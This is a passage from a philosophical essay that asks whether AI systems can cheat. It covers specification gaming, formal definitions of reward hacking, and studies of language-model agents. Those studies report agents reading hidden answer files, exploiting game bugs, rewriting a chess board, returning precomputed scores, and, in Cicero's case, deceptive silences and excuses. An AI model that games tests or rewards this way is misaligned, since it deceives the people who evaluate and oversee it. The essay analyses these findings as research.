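| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search usually helped KataGo, so rates at different numbers of visits aren't directly comparable. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbade.

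Lantz explains these defeats by saying that KataGo can't see that it is losing "over and over again, to a moron", because it has no concept of a game or of winning and losing. KataGo can't notice a losing streak, but that is because its network stays fixed and it doesn't remember earlier games. A person who forgot every game overnight could fall for the same trap each day and still be playing Go.

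The attacker is also a problem for this explanation. It too was a network that started from random parameters, so it had no more understanding of what a game is than KataGo did. Yet it found a weakness that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited in years of public use. Tseng and colleagues offer a narrower explanation, that KataGo fails to represent ring shapes in a way that carries over from one ring to the next, perhaps because this error rarely puts it at a disadvantage when it plays a copy of itself.

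Lantz also expected the problem to be easy to fix once people noticed and cared. KataGo's developers noticed and cared, but new attacks still worked in 2024. The attack shows that KataGo lacks something amateurs pick up easily, but it is much weaker evidence that what it lacks is the concept of a game.

### Experience, and the names of programs

An argument from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view, sets a stricter condition for playing than Lantz does. On this view, playing requires intentionality, which here means that a mind is directed at something. A tennis player aims to win the point and tries to read the opponent's intentions, and the two are playing a match only because both treat it as one. Computers, on this account, can't take part because they have inputs and outputs but no thoughts about anything. Chess against a computer is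 therefore only practice, just as hitting a ball against a wall is practice and not tennis.

If this is right, a machine can't cheat, because there is no shared activity for it to betray. But the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that computers have no thoughts about anything, which is close to what it is meant to establish. The claim is supported by the idea that each of us knows our own mind, and that long experience with other people justifies us in assuming that they have minds too, whereas we have no comparable experience with machines. That lack of experience is a reason to withhold judgement about whether machines have minds, but not to conclude that they don't. The argument also implies that someone who checkmates a computer hasn't won a game of chess, which few chess players would accept.

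The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a more modest argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the mental abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it something like G0034 instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood.

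McDermott's test can be applied to the boat by describing it without mental words. A procedure adjusted some numbers until a program's outputs made another number larger, and those outputs moved a picture of a boat in a circle. Nobody would think of cheating from that description alone. The idea comes from words like "agent", "reward" and "exploit", which are ordinary technical terms but also describe people. The test can't show that understanding is absent, because a description of a human brain as cells exchanging signals would also leave out cheating, but it does put the burden of proof on whoever uses the mental word.

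### Is the boat a spoilsport?

The pinball agent is a good test of the five conditions for cheating because its game has something like a rule against too much nudging. The agent stayed within that limit, so it didn't break the rule. But suppose a tournament had banned nudging altogether.

A rule would then be in force, whatever the agent was like. But the agent would not have accepted the rule and could not have known of it, because the ban would be in the tournament's documents and not in the pixels or the reward. (A language-model agent could have read those documents.) The agent would gain points by nudging, but it would not be breaking the rule to get them, since the rule played no part in producing the behaviour. It would also conceal nothing. So the agent would clearly meet one condition, and would meet a second only if any gain in score counts as acting for advantage.

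If the tournament instead ended a game at the first nudge, and did so during training, the agent would probably learn not to nudge. It would then treat the ban just as it treats the tilt, as a fact about which actions lose points, and would not be avoiding nudges out of respect for the rules.

Concealment might seem the easiest condition for a learner to meet by accident. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This misled the judges, but the training reinforced whatever they approved of and could have produced the same behavior in a system with no representation of judges.

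Suits classes someone who recognises neither the rules nor the goal of a game as a spoilsport, rather than a trifler or a cheat. A system that learns a game from scratch recognises neither, so by this scheme it should, oddly, be a spoilsport.

Calling the boat a spoilsport is absurd if it means that the boat is like someone who tips over the chessboard. A spoilsport knows there is a game and refuses to go along with it, whereas the boat made thousands of permitted moves and never interfered with the program. The boat only seems to fit the category because "doesn't recognise the rules" can mean either rejecting them or being unable to grasp them. Being unable to grasp the rules isn't enough to make something a spoilsport, since a chess clock can't grasp them either.

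Suits was classifying people, all of whom could have played properly. His categories work well for that, but they don't cover everything that can make moves on a chessboard. This supports the first view. But if the boat falls outside his categories because it can't recognise rules or goals, then so does a boat that finishes the race, and so does KataGo when it beats a professional. Anyone who says these systems can't cheat then has to explain how they can play or win.

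### Planes, children and Deep Blue

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one way to count machines as players. In his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, he pointed out that nobody can predict a good chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits. It works much better to assume that the machine wants to win and knows the rules, and then work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. In his view, a system that we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, in the only sense that matters.

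This makes KataGo a player most of the time, but it doesn't make the CoastRunners boat a cheat. We can predict the boat's behaviour well by assuming that it wants points, but not by assuming that it wants to win the race. Adding that it knows it shouldn't be circling doesn't improve the prediction. The stance fails for the Breakout agent. An agent that wanted points and knew what the button did would press it, so to explain why the paddle is stuck at the edge, we have to look at how the network works. Dennett expected such failures, and people have them too, but this agent fails at the simplest thing in the game.

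Lantz reports a friend's objection that saying AlphaGo doesn't play Go is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. This is a good point about playing and an even better one about winning, since who has won a game of Go depends on the stones on the board, just as flying depends on staying up in the air. Cheating, however, also depends on the player's intent. If two people make the same illegal bishop move, one from ignorance and the other on purpose, only the second has cheated. We couldn't tell which of them cheated from a description of the move alone, so a machine isn't a cheat just because it produces the same moves as one.

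Small children are a harder case for Lantz, because he counts them as players. He suggests that a young child with only a shaky grasp of the rules is the "quintessential game player", and he thinks a dog can play fetch, so on his view a player doesn't need to understand the rules. Lantz would presumably say that the child still knows that a game is going on and can get bored and wander off. That does distinguish the child from KataGo, but it has little to do with skill or rules. The child's case also suggests an answer to the problem about playing and winning. When a three-year-old moves twice in a row, adults usually explain turns to her rather than accuse her of cheating. She is playing, but she isn't yet able to cheat. If playing takes less understanding than cheating does, one can say that KataGo plays Go and still deny that the boat cheated.

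The last reply comes from Garry Kasparov's allegation, after he lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, that people had tampered with the program during play. A 1998 philosophical analysis of the dispute argued that tampering would have been unfair because it would have encroached on Deep Blue's autonomy, since each side in an individual contest of strategy has to make its own decisions. The analysis found no unfairness in the use of scouting information, which Kasparov had also complained about, though that complaint raised the question of what makes an artificial player the same individual from one game to the next.

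This conflicts with Lantz's idea that the real player is the program together with its developers. If IBM's team and Deep Blue had been a single player, a mid-game suggestion from the team would only have been part of that player's thinking. Kasparov's complaint makes sense because he had agreed to play the machine. But the complaint requires only enough autonomy that nobody else chooses the machine's moves, and the boat in the lagoon had that much. If Kasparov's suspicion had been correct, the cheats would have been people at IBM, and Deep Blue would have been the player whose game they interfered with.

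## The view that the words describe a mismatch with the designer's intent

The second view relies on Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming as a relation between what the system did, what its objective literally rewarded, and what the designer wanted. Only the designer needs a mind for this relation to hold. On this view, the boat can game its objective without knowing what a race is, just as a train can be late without knowing the timetable.

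The main example is a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking.

The definition also covers things that nobody would credit with understanding. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, to configure a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly but didn't oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver, and the signals it amplified from nearby computers were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to score well. Dharna and colleagues call this "cheating". It is hard to believe that transistors and switches literally cheated,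 but the circuit did satisfy the scoring test without doing what its designers intended.

Krakovna and colleagues think that whether the ability to find such solutions is desirable depends on one's aim. Finding a loophole is a good sign when someone is testing a learning algorithm on Atari games, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the stated objective. By that standard, the pinball agent that only nudged the table was a success. The same ability is a problem for someone who wants Lego bricks stacked. They blame the task specification rather than the algorithm, and they expect better algorithms to need more careful specifications, since a poor algorithm may never find the loophole.

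### Two reward functions that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They represent what the designer wants by a second reward function, the true reward, and call the one used in training the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π collects on average, and J₂(π) for its average total of true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

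J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, they are unhackable.

If the proxy reward in the invented race is points and the true reward is races won, counting a finish as a win, then finishing earns 150 points and one win, while looping earns 390 points and no wins. Switching from finishing to looping therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the two are hackable regardless of what the agent knows.

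Raising the finishing bonus from 50 to 300 seems to solve the problem. The table shows the result for two more policies as well, staying at the dock and tossing a coin at the start to decide between that and finishing.

| Policy | Average points (bonus of 300) | Average races won |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 400 | 1 |
| Loop | 390 | 0 |
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss: finish or stay | 200 | 0.5 |

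Among the three policies without a coin, points and wins never rank two policies in opposite orders. Looping scores more points than staying at the dock, but the two tie on wins. The coin toss introduces a reversal, because switching from it to the loop raises the points from 200 to 390 and lowers the wins from a half to none. A larger bonus wouldn't prevent such reversals. With a bonus of 1,000, a boat that finishes three times in ten and otherwise stays at the dock averages 330 points, still less than the loop's 390. This is a realistic worry, since a learner that seldom finishes may well raise its score by switching to the loop.

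Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the set includes every policy, even random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A useful simplification of the true reward is therefore always hackable. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an "open set", which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

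The proof relies on the fact that average total reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = the sum, over every situation s and action a, of R(s, a) × how often π takes a in s

Each reward function is like a constant slope over the space of possible visit counts, where later visits count for less if there is a discount factor. Unless two slopes point the same way, some direction leads up one and down the other, and an open set leaves room to move in that direction.

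The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. It does not show whether a learner will ever find the harmful switch, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change.

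An earlier paper claimed that, for a finite list of policies, a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists whenever at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. If the only policies in the boat race are finishing and looping, for example, a non-trivial proxy must rank them either as the true reward does or in reverse. A proxy can differ from the true reward harmlessly only if the list also includes a policy whose visit counts lie off the line through those two, such as staying at the dock.

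A less strict definition comes closer to ordinary usage. Laidlaw says in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that "you kind of know it when you see it", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tries to formalize that intuition. Under the definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For CoastRunners, the natural reference is ordinary human play, in which covering more of the course brings more points. With the bonus of 300, the proxy would not be hackable, since the policy with the most points then wins every race. But somebody has to choose the reference policy, and that choice requires a judgement about what normal play is.

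### Capability and exploitation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a bad proxy reward more. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents on the proxies, and measured the true reward. In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The aim was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast and left their own passengers stuck.

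Five of the nine proxies led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those cases behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. The drop occurred even though proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most cases. Letting the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely also lowered the true reward.

River Raid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river, was an exception. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. (Some agents, though, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

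One of the five failures is debatable. In a pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which a public health official might have called foresight. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included a political penalty for restricting people before the danger was visible.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Later results for language-model agents are mixed:

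- *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, found a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models as capability rose, but higher rates for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. All the models hacked far more when the problem was ambiguous, though there were only nine such problems.
- *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but never a gap of zero.
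- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the behaviour persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and also when the researchers changed the prompts.

*SpecBench* attributes the smaller gaps partly to stronger models being better at inferring what the tests were meant to check. A from-scratch learner has nothing to infer this from. Making it larger improves its search for high reward, including through loopholes, but gives it no information about what anybody wanted. Pan and colleagues' trend may therefore still hold for from-scratch learners even where it fails for language models.

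### Move 37 and the recovering shields

If the second view is right, it should separate a brilliant surprise from a perverse one. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo answered Lee Sedol with a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team, recalls that people thought the operator might have made a mistake (interview quoted in Dharna et al.). The move, now known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win, and professionals have since taken up the idea.

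AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go, which was also what its designers wanted. The convention about the third and fourth lines wasn't part of the objective or the designers' intent, so breaking it wasn't specification gaming. That verdict is right whether or not AlphaGo was creative.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learned agent controls each unit on one side. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recharge. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive when they could have destroyed them, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Like Move 37, this was a strange way to play that did very well by the stated objective. Unlike Move 37, it conflicted with what the designers wanted, which was for the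 agents to defeat the enemy.

Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum, and say that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". These two cases are easy to tell apart, but Move 37 could have been a defect if DeepMind had wanted a program to show students how professionals play. The second view can accept that nobody can classify a solution by looking at the board alone, just as nobody can tell whether a train is late by looking only at the train. It can also accept that a specification can match what its author wanted more or less closely.

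### The agents that left the battle

In some early experiments in the same StarCraft environment, researchers trained agents without the extra reward for damage. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which the researcher Jakob Foerster calls "pretty competent", then took over their units. Rewards went up, and the researchers at first assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

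This may not have missed the intended outcome, because the agents' side was winning its battles. If the true reward is battles won, it is the same as the proxy, and in Skalse and colleagues' terms there is nothing to hack. The two differ only if the true reward is battles won under the learned agents' own command. The researchers surely wanted that, since a test of learned teamwork is useless if another program does the fighting, but they had no reason to say so until the agents left.

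Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment, and they classify this case by how the researchers fixed it. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player couldn't intervene, so Dharna and colleagues count the behaviour as an exploit of the environment. They write that it would have been an exploit of the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

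This is a reasonable way to sort engineering faults, because it shows the next engineer where to look. It would be a bad way to judge a person, since we don't decide what a footballer did wrong by waiting to see which rule the league rewrites. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and Krakovna and colleagues do not need one because they count the training environment as part of the task specification. The classification fits the second view well because it describes a fault in the design, not the agents' state of mind.

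### Whose intention counts

The definition refers to "the intended outcome", but several people may have different intentions for the same game. The makers of CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets, OpenAI's researchers wanted a benchmark for racing, and some players may only want a high score. In the NetHack competition, the teams that kept their characters near the surface probably got what they wanted, while the organisers had hoped for progress through the dungeon. So the same behaviour can count as gaming or as success, depending on whose intention is used.

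One reply is to specify whose intention is meant. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, treats the exploitation of a faulty reward as a joint property of a trained model, the reward function that trained it, and the true reward. Someone with different wishes would supply a different true reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, states the usual choice in *steve2152's Shortform*, which defines reward hacking by what "whoever set up the RL reward" desired (RL is reinforcement learning). For the boat, that means OpenAI's researchers rather than the makers of CoastRunners. This seems right, because the game's score became a reward only when the researchers chose to train on it.

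Even one person's intention can be hard to determine. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting policy doesn't meet the user's expectations, and it traces some failures to the user's mistaken beliefs about the agent. In such a case, the objective might be fine for the agent the user imagined.

Meta built Cicero to play the negotiation game Diplomacy and trained it to send messages that matched its plans. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, Cicero stopped messaging players it was about to betray. When it had done something an ally would dislike, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra says that the honesty had a strategic purpose, since players stop trusting a liar. The silences and excuses served that purpose, so Cicero got around what its designers wanted only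 if they also valued honesty for its own sake.

### Intentions nobody had formed

Often nobody had considered the possibility. Krakovna and colleagues say that many of the assumptions behind a specification are "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Dharna and colleagues describe an early version of a hide-and-seek experiment in which the playground had no edge, and the hiders grabbed a wall to hide behind and ran away with it forever. The researchers had presumably never formed the intention that hiders should stay nearby.

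But people's intentions extend to cases they haven't imagined. Someone who asks a taxi driver to go to the airport doesn't want to go by way of another city, even if they never considered that route. A defender of the second view can therefore ask what the researchers would have said if they had heard the strategy described beforehand. This test works for the hide-and-seek agents and the StarCraft agents that ran away, but it works badly for Move 37, which many professionals would have called a mistake if someone had proposed it the day before. A better test is to ask what people would say once they know how a strategy turns out, though by then the result may have changed what they want.

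Surprising behavior doesn't always go against the designer's intent. Researchers training a simulated humanoid to walk in as many different ways as possible removed the rule that ended a trial when it fell over, to see what would happen. They had thought it impossible to move forward with the feet hardly touching the ground, but the humanoid fell and slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues class this as an exploit. But the researchers had asked for variety and got it, so by Krakovna and colleagues' definition it looks more like a discovery.

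### Does "gaming" bring in blame?

One might object that the second view defines "gaming" without reference to a mind, while the word still implies one. It suggests someone who knows the purpose of a rule and gets around it anyway, and a company that games the tax code has usually read it. Krakovna and colleagues use the comparison of a student who copies homework, and the student presumably knows better. Dharna and colleagues write of "mischief" among AI agents, a word with a similar implication.

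Technical words can lose such associations, though. *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, describes the built-in computer player as a set of handwritten rules with ten levels of difficulty, the strongest three of which "cheat by getting extra resources or privileged vision". No reader would think worse of the program, since the word only means that it doesn't play under the same conditions as its opponent.

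This reply works well for readers who know the idiom. It is less reassuring when researchers also use "cheat" for language models that seem to know what their users want, because a newspaper reader could easily assume that blame in one case also applies to the other.

Satisfying the letter of a request while missing its intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for cheating. An assistant asked to order a hundred rolls for the office kitchen, meaning paper towels, might innocently order bread. The assistant has done what was literally asked and missed the point, but hasn't cheated. A marathon runner who takes a taxi has cheated, but by breaking a rule that the organisers wrote down. The second view therefore explains "specification gaming" and "perverse strategy" well, but as an account of "cheating" it leaves out most of what the word means when applied to people.

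### The dispute over "reward hacking"

Researchers don't agree on the technical vocabulary either. Skalse and colleagues' paper defines "reward hacking", but it appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. In 2025 a sharper disagreement began over language models. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* reported that models "cheat" on the tests METR gives them, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

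Byrnes was sure that lying and cheating by a model such as OpenAI's o3 was bad, but was "confused why everyone is calling it 'reward hacking'". By his definition, reward hacking requires a high reward from the training procedure. METR acknowledged in a footnote that its tests don't supply one. It regarded the behaviour as evidence that the models had learned to cheat for reward in training and then carried the habit over. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts this as one possible cause, but suggests that sound training could also have taught the models to be persistent, and that this persistence later turned into cheating.

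The essay proposes two terms. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" describes the boat's case, in which training reinforced behaviour that scored well but that the developers didn't want. "Task gaming" means taking a shortcut on a task described to the model in words, such as overwriting the tests a program is supposed to pass. A model can do either without the other. If raters reward flattery, a model may learn to flatter without gaming any task. A model can also learn to game tasks even when its training rewards were correct. The essay would reserve "reward hacking" for the boat's case.

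*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that target a reward or measuring mechanism, and calls the broader class "specification gaming". By this definition, the StarCraft agents were arguably only gaming the specification, because they really did damage the enemy's shields. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* separates finding unintended solutions from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude, in stages, towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter doubted that the distinction was natural, citing a system that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer. Another replied that the timer was an input to the reward, like a camera, and not part of the reward itself.

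These senses are incompatible, since the boat is a standard case of reward hacking in Byrnes's sense but involves no task gaming and no tampering with the reward signal. The second view can accommodate most of these differences if the writer specifies which proxy and whose intention are meant, because both phenomena in the essay involve scoring well by a proxy while failing to do what somebody actually intended.

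This view works less well when the instructions rule out the trick. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a reward-hacking rate of 80 percent for one test with its original prompt, and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer likely intended. A model that ignores that request isn't satisfying the literal specification, unless the specification is taken to be the score alone. The boat had no way to receive such a request, so it could not have ignored one.

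## The view that a system cheats when it represents the rule it breaks

On the third view, a system cheats when it represents a rule, or the purpose of a task, and acts against it. Some language-model agents can therefore cheat, because a language model can read a request to use only the intended methods. Systems that learn a game from scratch, such as the one that steered the boat in CoastRunners, can't read such a request and so can't cheat.

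In Wordle, the player has a few attempts to guess a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters were right. Suppose a bug makes the game accept a kind of guess that its rules forbid and reveal part of the answer in return. A system learning from scratch would probably make the forbidden guess by chance, win more often and keep making it. A language-model agent might read the rules and the code, write that the guess is against the rules, and make it anyway. Both systems make the same moves, but on this view only the language-model agent has cheated.

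A model can have a rule in its training text, or even in its instructions, without applying it to the move it is making, just as people can forget a rule in the middle of a game. For the view to work, "represents" must therefore mean that the system connects the rule with its own act. Arguably, that connection must also influence what the system does, since otherwise a remark about the rules that had no effect on play would be enough.

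### Games with planted shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built the faulty Wordle game and many others like it. They started from TextArena, an open-source collection of text games, and gave each agent a set of computer files alongside the game. They planted shortcuts in those files, so their software could record automatically whenever an agent took one. There were four kinds, and the twelve language models they tested took them at very different average rates:

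- a hidden file containing the answer (12.7 percent of runs)
- a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read (34.8 percent)
- a file containing the opponent's private instructions (17.5 percent)
- a file that let the agent slip messages into what the opponent read (3.8 percent)

A run was three games in a row, and it counted if the agent took a shortcut in any of them. Reading the hidden answer was a shortcut, whatever the agent did next. Across all four kinds, the average share of runs that counted ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

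In further experiments with five of the models, most took more shortcuts as the games got harder, for example when they had only two guesses at Wordle instead of six. Telling them to follow the rules reduced the rate, and forbidding hacks outright reduced it further, though not to zero. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts under such pressure.

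The effect of forbidding hacks is evidence for the third view, since a sentence about fair play could not have changed what the pinball agent did. But it is less clear which rules the agents were breaking. In the main comparison, the Wordle instructions mentioned that the agent could use the files and did not forbid it to read any of them. Roth and colleagues left the instructions vague on purpose, because real assignments are vague too. An agent that opened the answer file therefore broke at most an unstated rule, unlike one that broke a stated rule of Wordle by making a forbidden guess.

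### Accident, curiosity or intent

Roth and colleagues ask whether the hacks are intentional. They compare the agents to a child learning Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A child may break that rule by mistake even after someone has explained it. Roth and colleagues think mistakes become a less likely explanation as models become more capable, and offer two arguments that the hacks are deliberate.

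The first argument is based on reasoning traces, the text that many language models produce before they act. While playing Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o3 wrote, "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." In a trace from Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the faulty guess but set it aside as a violation of the rules, went back to listing possible words, and then began looking for where the game stored the secret word. This looks like an agent that distinguishes a stated rule from an unstated one and lets the stated one affect its choice.

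Other traces are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it would check the files for hints, but a player who thought the files were part of the puzzle would do the same. These are also selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often a hack came with an admission.

The other argument is that agents repeat their hacks. Roth and colleagues had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Two never took the shortcut in this setting. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again.

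This repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it doesn't show that the agent knew of a rule against what it was doing. Someone who didn't know the answer file was off limits would also read it before every game. The boat in the lagoon likewise repeated its behavior for as long as the game lasted.

A smaller experiment suggests that some agents may have been in that position. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the Wordle answer. At the easiest level, they told the agent where the file was. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read it in every run at that level, but never at the harder levels. An agent could reasonably take being told about a file as permission to open it. Roth and colleagues accept that one can't always tell whether a hack is intentional, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident.

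### Cheating as a breach of expected honesty

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the expectations clearer in *CheatBench*, which counts an agent as cheating if it attempts to violate the expectations of honest work that its assignment establishes. Those expectations don't have to be stated. A job interviewer who sets a test doesn't list every forbidden kind of help, but the candidate is still supposed to do the work. This is close to D'Agostino's idea that unwritten conventions are part of a game.

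An agent may look around and find a clue, but it cheats only if it acts on the clue. Attempts count as cheating even if they fail or the agent later admits to them.

One category consists of thirty chess and twenty Go positions, each of which the agent should be able to win. The opponent is a strong chess or Go program, but the instructions describe it as another model's agent, in a tournament intended to evaluate playing ability. They also encourage the agent to look through the files, which reveal a service that can recommend moves. Asking that service for help counts as cheating, although nothing in the instructions forbids it. The nine agents behaved very differently:

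| Agent | Cheating in chess and Go | Average over ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

(One of the ten categories measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards what the user believes, so the averages aren't purely rates of cheating.)

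DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the board games but cheated in every episode of five other categories, so it would be misleading to call it either honest or a cheat without naming the task. The averages also don't show how often these agents would cheat in ordinary work, because in several categories honest work could not succeed. In a jigsaw task, for example, the checking program rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only a planted number. The agents weren't told this, but they saw their honest attempts fail.

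The wording of a task mattered a great deal. Adding "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4 to 2.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0 to 13.1, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9 to 58.9. Phan and colleagues also repeated an existing chess test that left a chess engine within reach and whose instructions said it measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When they changed that one sentence to say the test measured chess ability "with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine fell from 90 to 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30 percent to zero, over twenty games each.

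Phan and colleagues' explanation is that no language model can beat the best chess program by its own play, so the original sentence left unclear what the agent was supposed to do. This is plausible, and it means some of what the original test counted as cheating may have been a reasonable reading of an odd request. Their definition allows for this because it depends on what the assignment leads one to expect. But the definition doesn't require the agent to have noticed that expectation, so a high score alone doesn't establish cheating in the third view's sense.

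### Rewriting the chessboard

A 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, is a clearer case because every chess player knows the rule. The researchers asked language-model agents to play against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and gave them access to the files that ran the game. Some agents altered the stored position in their own favour, which is very close to what Suits's cheat does with the knight.

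Accounts of the study give different rates. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8 percent. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) gives a rate of 88 percent of runs for o3. It also reports that the older chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hacked the game only when the researchers nudged them towards it.

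The figures may differ because they count different things. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the study's definition of a hack included making an unexpected move, on the grounds that the agent might be trying to confuse the engine. They object that the agent might just have played badly. They accept that o3 often hacked the game, because rewriting the board isn't a chess move and so can't be just a bad one.

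In the study, agents were especially likely to change the board when told that they couldn't win by normal play. A person might take that as a hint to do so, and then the task is no longer quite a game of chess. The study therefore shows that agents break a rule they almost certainly encountered in training, but it leaves some doubt about whether they took that rule to apply.

### Asking the model afterwards

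In one programming task, o3 was supposed to write a fast routine, but it instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners agent, which could not have known that it was exploiting anything. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its exploits matched what the user wanted. These answers are evidence against the idea that o3 simply agrees with whatever accusation a question implies, but they also mean that it may not have recognised some of its exploits as exploits.

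An answer given afterwards shows that the model can judge the act, but not that it did so beforehand. People often realise that a remark was rude only when somebody asks them about it. OpenAI let METR look at some of o3's reasoning, and the flagged examples that METR read contained reasoning about the exploits. So o3 had planned the exploits, but it could have done so without judging that they were forbidden.

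In two of METR's other cases, whether the agent cheated can depend on what it believed. In a programming contest task, agents often assumed the answers were stored nearby and tried to read them, but there were none. METR counted this but wasn't sure it was really cheating. On the third view it was probably attempted cheating, like a pupil searching the teacher's desk for an answer sheet that isn't there. In another task, models used operations that the instructions had ruled out, and METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting weak enforcement or had lost track of the instruction. If they had lost track of it, they resemble the beginner with the bishop.

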